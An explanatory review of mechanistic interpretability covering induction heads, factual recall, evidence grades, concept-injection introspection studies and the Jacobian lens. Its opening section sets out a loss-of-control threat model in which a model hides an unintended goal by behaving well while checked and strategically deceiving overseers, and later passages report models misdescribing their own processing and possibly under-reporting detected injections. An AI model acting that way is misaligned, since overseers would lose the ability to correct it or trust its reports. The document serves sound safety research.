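# Safety-relevant capabilities of language models that still lack a mechanistic explanation

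## What counts as explaining a capability, and what has been explained so far?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train first to predict the next piece of a text and then to act as an assistant. Its behaviour depends on its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers choose the training procedure and the data, but they do not write the steps by which the model translates a sentence or adds two numbers. The survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) points out that they almost never know these steps either. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover them. By December 2026 it had a step-by-step account of how small models copy text, and partial accounts of how larger ones recall facts and add numbers. It had nothing comparable for four capabilities that arguments about AI risk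 depend on: having goals, knowing one's situation, deceiving strategically and carrying out long plans.

These four belong together because the usual argument that people could lose control of an AI system depends on all of them. Suppose training leaves a model with a goal that its developers did not intend. If the goal shows in the model's behaviour, they can retrain it. For the goal to survive, the model has to behave well while people are checking, which requires situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is, how it came to be and what circumstances it is in. It also has to mislead people because doing so serves the goal, without being told to, which is strategic deception. Finally, the model can do little damage in a single reply, so it has to pursue the goal through many steps and setbacks, which is long-horizon agency. If any one of these is missing, the argument is much weaker.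 For example, a deceptive model without situational awareness would deceive at the wrong moments, and developers would catch it. Introspection and planning play supporting roles. Overseers rely on introspection whenever they ask a model what it is doing and act on the answer, and acting over a long period requires some ability to plan.

### The parts of a transformer and the tools for studying it

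Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts off the residual stream at that position. A stack of layers then reads from the stream and adds to it:

new vector = old vector + what the attention heads add + what the MLP adds

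After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which supplied much of the field's terminology, describes the residual stream as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and whatever one layer writes to it stays there for later layers unless one of them deletes it.

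An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. Elhage and colleagues describe this in terms of two circuits. The QK circuit determines where the head reads from. The head computes a query from the vector at the current position and a key from the vector at each available position, and the better a key matches the query, the larger that position's share of attention. The OV circuit determines what information the head copies from those positions and the form in which it writes that information. An MLP, the other component of each layer, transforms the vector at each position separately.

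A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, as opposed to its fixed weights. A feature is a direction in activation space that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and a circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. Two standard tools, linear probes and sparse autoencoders, analyse activations without changing them. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to test whether activations contain readable information about something, such as whether a sentence is true. A high score shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Researchers have to choose the concept before they train a probe, but not before they train a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that learns to express each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then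 work out what each feature stands for from the texts that activate it. Single neurons are poor units for this analysis because most of them respond to several unrelated things. A transcoder similarly uses a few features from a large dictionary to reproduce what an MLP computes.

Other tools interfere with the computation. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations to see how the output changes. Ablation removes or neutralises a component, such as by setting its output to zero, to see what stops working. Damage almost anywhere worsens a network's performance a little, so the informative comparison is with removing other components of the same kind.

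Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, on the text "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In a second run, they added random noise to the tokens for "Space Needle" so that the model would likely fail. In a third, they kept the noise but restored a single activation from the first run. If this brings back "Seattle", that activation carried information needed for the answer. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring one vector, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points.

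The newest standard tool is the attribution graph, a map of which features influenced other features and the output on a single prompt. Researchers build it from transcoder features and usually hold the attention patterns fixed, so the graph does not show why the attention heads attended where they did.

### A worked example: the induction head

In the string A B C D A, each letter stands for an arbitrary token. If the text is repeating itself, the next token is B. Elhage and colleagues found that two-layer transformers without MLPs learn to make this prediction using a pair of attention heads, one in each layer.

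The first head, a previous-token head, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the identity of the token there into the residual stream. The second, the induction head, computes its query from the token at the last position, A, and its keys from what the first head wrote.

| Position | Token | Note written by the first head | Matches the query "A"? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | none | no |
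| 2 | B | preceded by A | yes |
| 3 | C | preceded by B | no |
| 4 | D | preceded by C | no |
| 5 | A | preceded by D | no |

So the second head attends from position 5 to position 2. It does not attend to the A at position 1, because each key encodes only the identity of the preceding token. The head's OV circuit then copies the token at position 2, which raises the logit of B. In general, the head at position *i* attends to any position *j* whose preceding token equals the token at *i*, and raises the logit of the token at *j*.

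This account makes predictions that could have failed. Nothing in it depends on which tokens A and B are, so it should hold for nonsense. Elhage and colleagues fed the model random tokens in a sequence repeated three times, and the heads still attended to the right place. The weights should also show the two operations, and they do: in every induction head of the model, the matrix that compares tokens and the matrix that copies them both had mostly positive eigenvalues, roughly what one expects of a matrix that maps tokens to themselves. (The eigenvalue test is good evidence of copying and, as they acknowledge, falls short of proof.)

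A third prediction is that a one-layer model should be unable to do this, since it has no earlier head to shift the keys. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Models with two or more layers acquire most of this ability in a short window early in training, when induction heads also appear, while one-layer models never acquire much of it. But one-layer models did learn in context after the researchers changed the architecture so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key, which supplies the missing shift directly.

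Ablation gives the most direct confirmation. Olsson and colleagues removed heads from small models at run time and found that induction heads produced almost all in-context learning in the models without MLPs. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests what each layer contributes. Cutting the first-layer heads' direct connection to the output, while leaving their route through the second layer, lowered accuracy by 0.01 of a percentage point, to 99.98%, as one would expect if the first-layer heads only prepare information for the second-layer heads to use.

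The evidence is thinner for larger models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and later work has filled part of the gap. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested a model with 124 million weights on random A B ... A sequences drawn from about 9,900 possible tokens. The model gave B in 16.1% of cases. Removing three induction heads and three previous-token heads reduced this to 0.85%, whereas removing a matched random set of heads from the same layers reduced it to 10.6%. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) report in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* that, in models with 7 to 9 billion weights, removing the heads that score highest on induction weakens the tendency to continue a repeated sequence. In the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, the probability of the right next word fell from 0.043 with one such head removed to 0.014 with a hundred removed,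 and removing random heads usually had the opposite effect. Llama-3.1-8B showed hardly any such tendency to begin with, so its ablation results are not very informative.

Two questions about induction heads in large models remain open. The first is which heads do the copying. Xu trained one small model six times from different random starting points on a related task, recalling a code word from earlier in the text, and the heads chiefly responsible differed from run to run. The second, more serious question is how some induction heads in large models do much more than copy. Olsson and colleagues describe one that attends to the matching word in another language, and another that, given lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue pear: 3", puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. They suspect these heads apply the same two-step scheme to abstract features instead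 of exact tokens, but could not reverse engineer them.

### Factual recall and arithmetic

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) sets out the standard three-step account of factual recall. Given "Beats Music is owned by", early MLP layers first add a range of information associated with the company to the vector at the last subject token, "Music". Information about the relation, "is owned by", then moves to the final position. Last, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract the matching attribute, "Apple". Geva and colleagues observed this extraction in about 70% of the predictions they studied in two models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a simplified picture of the first step, in which a single large MLP weight connects a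 "Golden Gate Bridge" neuron to an "in San Francisco" neuron. Real models are more complicated, and *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes several independent mechanisms whose contributions add up to the answer.

The location of factual recall also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places it in the MLP layers of Llama models but in the early attention layers of Qwen models. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that has to process a name before the fact is available (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*). In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, this set averaged about six layers, often with gaps between them, and in 80% of cases a different and deeper set could replace it. They call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading",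 but acknowledge that it is unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative sets without intervention. Even for the main set, researchers had by June 2026 identified the layers and the direction in which information flows, but not what each layer computes.

Arithmetic is also better understood in small models than in large ones. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, by a Fourier-transform strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. In outline, the network treats numbers as angles. To add *a* and *b* modulo a prime *p*, it represents *a* by cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), where *w* = 2π*k*/*p* for some whole number *k* between 1 and *p* − 1, and does the same for *b*. The identity cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*), with its partner for the sine, gives the angle of the sum.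 The network then scores each candidate answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)), which is highest only for the correct answer. Using several values of *k* pushes the scores of near misses further down. In 2025 Anthropic researchers published an attribution graph of a large model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adding 36 and 59. Two groups of features worked in parallel, one on the rough size of the sum and one on its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked, the model describes its method differently. The analysis covers short sums, one prompt at a time, and not long calculations.

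### Four grades of evidence

Researchers use the same words for results of very different strength. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that "mechanism", "feature" and "circuit" can refer to different quantities and interventions in different papers. A fixed scale of four grades makes findings easier to compare.

| Grade | What researchers have shown | What can still be missing |
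| --- | --- | --- |
| Decodable | They can read the information from the activations | Any effect on behaviour |
| Steerable | Changing it changes behaviour in the expected way | Which components are responsible |
| Localised | They know the components responsible | What those components compute |
| Explained | They know the steps, and the steps predict new cases | The same knowledge for other models and inputs |

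The top grade is close to the definition of a mechanistic explanation in the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which requires an account to be localised, composed of parts that fit together, able to predict new examples and testable by intervention. Under this definition, an explanation always covers a particular behaviour on a particular range of examples. Within those limits, literal copying in two-layer models and modular addition in a small transformer have been explained. Factual recall has only been roughly localised.

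The gaps between the lower grades are easy to overlook. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a variable can be present in a network, researchers can attribute an effect to it, and they can change the output by disturbing it, but none of these implies another, and all three can hold without the network using the variable in the way they claim. In the induction table, for example, the first head writes "preceded by C" at position 4. A probe could read that note perfectly, yet erasing it leaves the prediction at B, so the prediction doesn't depend on it. If the note is instead overwritten with "preceded by A", the second head splits its attention between positions 2 and 4, and D becomes a likely continuation. Steering can therefore work on a note that played no part in the original prediction. It shows what a network can respond to, which may differ from what drives the network without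 intervention.

Researchers do not always reach the grades in order, either. Meng and colleagues developed a method for rewriting a fact in one MLP layer, and took its success as support for their claim about where the fact was. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) undercuts that inference. The layer that patching identifies is a poor guide to which layer is best to edit, because where a model carries a fact is a separate question from where an intervention changes it. Even sound localisation can mislead researchers about function. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) argues that an attention head can matter to a behaviour, carry readable information and have a reversible effect when ablated, but that researchers still need matched interventions to support the role they assign to it.

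*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as it operated live websites. At each step the model had a list of available actions, but about a third of the 2,071 actions it chose were not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist. A linear probe on the last token of the prompt predicted these errors before the model had written anything, with an AUROC of 0.80. (AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen valid action, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect.) Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the errors and spoiled 7% of the valid actions. The failure is therefore decodable and steerable, which places it partway up the scale above.

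The model's tendency to choose nonexistent buttons has not been localised to specific components. Aghzal and colleagues strengthened and weakened many combinations of attention heads and MLP layers, and the best combination corrected 8.9% of the errors. Patching showed that the list of actions in the prompt influenced the model's choice, but not which property of the list made it more likely to choose a nonexistent button. The steering direction lost much of its effect after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions.

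## How does a model detect a change made to its own activations?

A model introspects when its report about an internal state is caused by that state and not merely inferred from the text. This is hard to test in conversation because training data contain many descriptions of people's thoughts, which a model can imitate whatever its activations are. Researchers avoid this problem by adding a known signal to the activations and asking the model whether it detects one, so they can check the answer. By September 2026, two groups had traced parts of the mechanism that produces the model's reply.

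### The concept-injection experiment

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method, concept injection, using Anthropic's Claude models. To get a vector for a word such as "bread", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and recorded the residual stream at one layer, at the last token before the reply. Subtracting the average of the same recording over many other words leaves roughly what is particular to bread:

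v(bread) = h(bread) − average of h(other words)

The researcher then adds this vector at the same layer while the model reads something unrelated:

new h = h + α · v(bread)

Here α is the injection strength. The prompt stays the same. In it, the model is told that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its activations, and is asked whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The injection begins just before the line that announces the trial and continues through the model's reply.

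The detection rate is the share of injected trials in which the model reports an injected thought, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean trials, with no injection, in which it does so. Neither rate is informative alone, since a model that always answers "yes" detects every injection but also raises a false alarm on every clean trial. A stricter score also requires the model to name the injected concept, and Lindsey counted a success only if the model claimed detection before mentioning that concept. This order matters because a model steered towards "bread", for example, tends to start talking about bread and could then notice the change by reading its own output. A second language model judged the replies. At the best injection strength, and at a layer about two thirds of the way through the network, Claude Opus 4.1 met the strict standard in about 20% of trials. The production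 Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 clean trials.

Lindsey sets four criteria for introspection:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: the report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- Internality: the causal path stays inside the network and does not run through text that the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state, and does not simply turn the state into words.

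The fourth criterion is the hardest to show. Suppose someone steers a model towards "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The reply "I am thinking about love" would be accurate and grounded, but steering could produce it just by raising the probability of the word "love". Asking whether there is an injected thought makes this shortcut less likely, because a vector for "bread" has no obvious connection with the word "yes". Lindsey treats correct answers to this question as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion and does not claim to have found the representation itself.

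### Evidence carriers and gates in Gemma3-27B

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for the circuit behind this ability in Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model with 62 layers and publicly available transcoders. They injected 500 concept vectors at layer 37 with strength 4. The model detected 38% of the injections on average, with no false alarms. It detected "garlic" in every trial and "trees" in 97% of trials, but it never detected 63 of the concepts, including "silk" and "mirrors". In one "mirrors" trial, the model denied detecting anything and then remarked on the limits of self-perception, so the vector was probably influencing its text anyway.

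To find the components responsible, researchers replaced the output of one component at a time with its average from clean runs. Replacing whole attention layers' outputs changed little. Replacing the output of the MLP in layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This MLP was also the only component whose output significantly raised detection when copied from an injected run into a clean one.

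Macar and colleagues then ranked transcoder features by how strongly each pushes the answer towards "No" and away from "Yes", and took the top 200 as candidate gates. The top-ranked feature, in layer 45, responds in ordinary text to tokens that come just before an emphatic "no". On the injection prompt, it is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls as the injection gets stronger, whether the researchers add the vector or subtract it. This suggests that the gates produce "No" by default and that an injection suppresses them. When the researchers held the gates at their values from runs without an injection, detection in injected runs fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Setting the gates to their injected-run values on prompts without an injection produced false detections in up to 25.1% of trials. The 200 features that push hardest towards "Yes" did not matter, which fits a circuit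 where the model answers "Yes" because the injection has weakened the push towards "No".

A single transcoder feature cannot compute an upside-down V, because its activity rises as the input moves one way along a direction and falls as it moves the other way. Upstream features, called evidence carriers, therefore have to combine several directions. Each carrier becomes more active the further an injection pushes along the direction it responds to, and each slightly suppresses the gates. Some are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responds to "granite", and others respond to interjections and informal transitions. Carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, whereas the gates are in layers 45 to 61. For the six concepts tested, holding the carriers that feed the main gate at their clean values roughly doubled the gate's activity.

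There are hundreds of thousands of carriers, and no small group of them is essential. Detection fell only gradually as Macar and colleagues neutralised more of them, reaching 13.8% after 441,000. Naming the concept relies largely on other components in later layers. The researchers tested this by making the reply begin with a claim of detection, so that the model only had to name the concept. Restoring the gates then lowered its success rate from 57.7% to 46.2%, a much smaller drop than for detection.

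Some concept vectors may be detected partly because they happen to lie along a single direction that makes "yes" more likely, but this simpler explanation cannot fully explain detection. Macar and colleagues tested it by taking the average difference between the vectors that the model usually detects and those it usually misses. If this direction were the whole mechanism, replacing a detectable concept's component along it with that of an undetectable concept would abolish detection, and swapping everything else would have no effect. The first swap cut detection from 66.1% to 39.0%, and the second cut it to 44.4%. They also injected the difference between two concepts, A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If only one direction mattered, at most one of these could trigger detection, but both did in 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts.

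### What post-training adds and what it hides

The base version of Gemma3-27B, which has had no training as an assistant, cannot do the task. It reported detecting an injected thought in 42.3% of trials with no injection, and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, at injection strengths up to 4. The leading gate's upside-down V is much weaker in this model, and no single layer stands out.

The developers of the open model OLMo-3.1-32B published a copy after each stage of training, so the ability can be tested at each stage. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies, OLMo claimed detection 11.5 percentage points more often on clean trials than on injected ones. After the next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, it claimed detection 9.8 points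 more often on injected trials. Macar and colleagues then ran their own smaller training experiments to see which part of DPO was responsible. Training on the preferred replies alone did not produce the ability, and randomly swapping the "preferred" and "rejected" labels nearly eliminated it. The subject matter was less important, since the ability appeared whichever domain they left out, from mathematics to safety. They did not find out why learning to prefer one reply to another would produce a detector for injected vectors.

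Other parts of post-training seem to hide the ability. Researchers can estimate a refusal direction from the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and on harmless requests, and removing this direction makes the model refuse much less often. In Gemma3-27B, at strength 2, removing it raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still behaved as before. Macar and colleagues suggest that refusal training teaches models to deny having internal states, and that models then also deny noticing an injection. This fits with their finding that extra preference training, which rewarded models for saying they have a functional counterpart of human inner states, improved discrimination in all five models they tried. A model with a low detection rate may therefore detect more injections than it reports.

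### Gate heads and router heads

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that lists ten labelled words. The researchers inject a concept vector at one of the words, or at none, and the model must answer with that word's label or with "none". They take whichever of the eleven permitted answers has the highest logit at the first output position, so the task needs no judge, and the model has not yet written anything from which it could infer the injection. "Yes" is not a permitted answer. The table gives averages over six ways of labelling the words.

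| Model | Correct position, injected trials | Correct "none", clean trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing among the ten positions would give 10%. The scores overstate how well the models locate concepts in general, because Zou and colleagues first searched each model's English vocabulary for the 300 concepts it located best. Performance also depends heavily on the labels. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of trials without an injection and falsely reported one on the rest.

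Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads. The 32 gate heads in the middle layers of each model affect whether the model reports a position at all. Replacing their outputs in an injected run with those from a clean run raised the share of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in Llama and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The one or two router heads in a later layer help select the position. They attend to the token right after the injected word. When the researchers forced this attention onto the token after a different word, Qwen gave that other word's label in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%.

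To test how the gate and router heads work together, the researchers started from a clean run and replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs with those from an injection at another. The models named the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. In a further test on injected runs, the researchers set the gate heads to their clean values and left the router heads unchanged. The models then answered "none" in 76%, 54% and 74% of trials, so location information in the router heads is often not enough to produce a report. The two groups' roles are not fully separate, since both affect how often the model reports something.

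The gate heads also help explain why models miss some concepts. Concepts that the models locate well changed the attention keys only 1.08 to 1.22 times as much as concepts they locate poorly, but the gate heads' queries responded to the main change 1.20 to 1.80 times as strongly. How well an injection matches what these heads respond to seems to matter more than its size.

### Are these the same mechanism?

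Both papers describe gates, but they mean different things by the word. For Macar and colleagues, gates are MLP features in Gemma3-27B that are active by default and promote "No" until an injection suppresses them. For Zou and colleagues, they are attention heads whose response to an injection promotes a report. Macar and colleagues found no attention head that was critical by itself, and Zou and colleagues did not examine MLPs.

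Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. In Lindsey's set-up, the injected vector is present at the position where the answer forms, so the MLPs there can respond to it directly. In the ten-word task, the vector is at an earlier token, so any circuit has to use attention heads to carry its effects to the final position. The methods also differ. A transcoder only approximates an MLP, and a search for the 32 most effective heads will return 32 heads however many the model uses.

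The gate heads may deliver evidence that suppresses "No" features like those in Gemma3-27B. Neither paper tests this, and Zou and colleagues leave open whether these heads contribute to free-form reports. The obvious experiment is to apply both papers' interventions to one model on one task.

### Is detection a form of introspection?

Steering might simply make models more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and saw no increase in "yes" answers. But Macar and colleagues describe an experiment on Mistral-22B in which injection shifted the answer towards "yes" about as much for "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as for the introspection question.

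Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, ran stricter controls on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Plain factual questions again showed little general bias toward answering yes, but a bias appeared when they kept the wording of the injection experiment and asked about something absurd. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it claimed in 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and agreed in 16% that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Detection rates for real injections were 30% to 60% in comparable settings, so a readiness to affirm strange claims could explain much, but not all, of the raw rate. At many other layers, Qwen claimed that another model had received an injection about as often as it claimed to have received one itself, so detection rates there are poor evidence that it detects changes to its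 own activations.

The trials where the models denied an injection also provide evidence against a pure "yes" bias. Lederman and Mahowald converted the activations of middle layers into word probabilities, as if those layers were the last. The ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in clean trials before later layers brought it down. On ordinary questions with the answer "no", injection lowered the ratio instead. Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, had reported a similar hidden signal in a smaller Qwen model. The ten-word task is more direct evidence, because a general shift towards "yes" would not help a model pick the right word out of ten.

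Another objection accepts that detection is real but questions whether it shows introspection. According to Zou and colleagues' summary of *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the results are consistent with generic anomaly detection, and ask for evidence of a separate process that represents the model's own states. Lederman and Mahowald provide good evidence for the anomaly-detection explanation. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, it said "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases, whatever the real concept was. Stopping the injection before the reply began barely changed detection, but for injections at later layers, it made the model mention the right word much less often. Correct guesses also tended to come later in the reply than wrong ones. The model seems to detect that something is unusual first, and to find the right word only afterwards,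 while the injection continues.

Zou and colleagues reply that a generic detector should respond to any large disturbance. When they injected random directions of the same length as their concept vectors, the models located 0.8%, 6.7% and 0% of them, and reported positions no more often than on clean trials. But this comparison favors the concept vectors, because the researchers had selected them for high accuracy and tuned the layer and strength to suit them, and did neither for the random directions.

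A later experiment on a similar task got a different result. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector into one of nine sentences and asked the base version of OLMo 3 32B which sentence it was. The model was right in 89.6% of trials. Half of the trials used random directions, so even if the model got every concept vector right, it must have located at least 79% of the random ones. The results may differ because this task had no "none" option. Random directions could leave a usable trace that isn't enough to make a model name a position when it can answer "none" instead.

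The evidence that detection ignores content is compatible with the evidence that it depends on the concept. A detector can be far more sensitive to garlic than to silk and still signal only that something is there. The circuit in Gemma3-27B works this way, with many concept-specific carriers feeding a common set of gates. Whether this counts as introspection depends partly on the definition. Zou and colleagues argue that anomaly detection qualifies under Lindsey's criteria if the report is grounded, internal and more than a direct translation of the disturbance.

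It is harder to establish whether the model has direct access to the disturbance or infers it, for instance because the injected vector makes ordinary text in the prompt look improbable. Lederman and Mahowald once thought they had evidence for direct access, because at some layers Qwen reported injections into itself far more often than into another model. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer, and long prompts about Qwen itself gave similarly low rates. The gap often persisted with a short prompt about another model, but that prompt used an unfamiliar chat format. They now say they are less confident that the model has direct access.

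Rubin and colleagues show how little access locating an injection might need. They trained a linear probe to identify the altered sentence from the activation at the final token. It reached 37.2% in a network with random, untrained weights, where chance is about 11%, because attention carries traces of the disturbance to later tokens even before training. After 8.4 billion tokens of training the probe reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. A model that later learns to answer correctly may therefore be using a trace that was easy to read all along. (The usual caveat about probes applies, and the model's 89.6% fell to 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.)

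Their result also complicates the role of post-training, since a base model located injections well, while the base models that Macar and colleagues tested could not report whether one had occurred. The tasks differ, so the results are compatible. One possible explanation is that base models already carry usable information about an injection, and preference training adds a reliable default of "No" that the injection can override.

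### How far the explanation reaches

On the four-grade scale, detection of an injected vector is localised, and in Gemma3-27B it is partway to explained. Researchers can describe a sequence of steps in that model, and the components have some predictive value. The activity of 4,500 transcoder features accounted for 62% of the variation in detection rates between concepts in cross-validation, compared with 44% for the concept vectors alone. The heads that Zou and colleagues selected using ordered digits as labels also had the expected effects when the labels were letters or number words, or were shuffled. Neither circuit explains how a network establishes what its normal activations would have been. Lindsey pointed out that this baseline changes with the prompt, so comparing activations with one fixed vector would not work.

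This evidence doesn't show where reports of naturally occurring beliefs or aims fall on the scale. The injections are artificial and often large. In the ten-word task, the injected vectors were three to six times as long as the activations they altered. A goal that a model acquired in training would be part of its usual activity, so there is no reason to expect a mechanism that responds to unusual activity to detect it.

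Lindsey ran one experiment closer to ordinary use, in which the researcher put an unrelated word into the model's previous reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Models usually said they had not, but Claude Opus 4.1 did so less often if the researcher had injected the matching concept before the word. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network, earlier than the best layer for detecting injected thoughts, which suggests a separate mechanism. An explanation of one kind of self-report may therefore not apply to another. Anthropic's later work on the J-space, the representations that a model is disposed to put into words, takes a different approach to the wider question.

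Safety researchers already use steering to test and control models, and these experiments show that some models can detect it. Zou and colleagues suggest monitoring the gate heads in the detection circuits to find out when a model has done so.

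## How much of its own processing can a model report?

Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribes how it adds 36 and 59. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked the model how it had reached 95, and it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Its attribution graph instead showed two parallel routes. One finds the last digit using features that work like entries in an addition table, so that a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 together promote answers ending in 5. Training data contain many explanations of carrying, so a model can give one without any access to its own arithmetic.

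But the injection experiments suggest that some reports depend on internal states. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers published a method for finding the activations that a model can put into words, and evidence about what else those activations do.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the effect of a small nudge. If someone nudges the residual stream at layer ℓ and position *t*, the final-layer vectors at that position and at later ones change too. For a small enough nudge, the change is proportional to it, and a matrix called the Jacobian gives the proportions. The researchers average this matrix over 1,000 prompts, over all positions *t*, and over all positions *t′* from *t* onwards:

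J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

To read an activation h at layer ℓ, they multiply it by this average and then apply the model's own last step:

lens(h) = softmax( W · norm( J(ℓ) h ) )

Here norm is the model's usual rescaling, W is the unembedding matrix, which produces the logits, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in effect replaces all the remaining layers with one fixed matrix. It produces a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later.

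Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts separates a general disposition to say a word from the use that one prompt makes of the concept. Suppose a prompt asks how many legs a spider has. Pushing the activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely, and the Jacobian for that prompt would include this effect. Few other texts connect spiders with the number 8, so the effect mostly averages out over many prompts, while the tendency to say "spider" remains. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes the reading mathematically as an expectation over the model's future outputs, and finds that it consists mostly of a few concepts and the near future.

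The logit lens, an older method that Lederman and Mahowald used to look for suppressed "yes" answers, leaves out J(ℓ). It agrees with the J-lens in the last few layers, but the J-lens gives readable results earlier in the network.

Each token has its own J-lens vector at each layer, the direction that raises that token's score. The J-space is the set of all sums of a few of these vectors, usually 25 at most, with positive weights. Without this limit, the vectors could combine to produce almost any activation, because a vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions.

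Most of the experiments swap one concept for another:

new h = h + V(c′ − c)

V contains the J-lens vectors of the two concepts, c is how much of each is present in h, and c′ is c with the two amounts swapped. The rest of the activation stays the same.

### Report, control and silent reasoning

Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens reading, and when they swapped it for "Rugby", the model named rugby. This result was expected, since they chose J-lens vectors for their effect on output words. A better test uses concept vectors made by Lindsey's recipe, which doesn't use the lens. The researchers split each vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's variance, roughly its squared length. But with both parts rescaled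 to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The remainder's rate fell to zero when the researchers also held the relevant J-space amounts at their original values, so it had affected the answer only through the J-space.

Models can also change what is in the J-space when told to. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, and "orange" was the top reading across a range of layers. When it was told to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared, followed by "seven" in later layers. This control is imperfect, because telling a model to ignore a concept made the concept appear less often than telling the model to think about it, but more often than not mentioning it.

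The test of silent reasoning used prompts with an unstated middle step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" partway through the network, and swapping it for "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap made the matching new answer the top output 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

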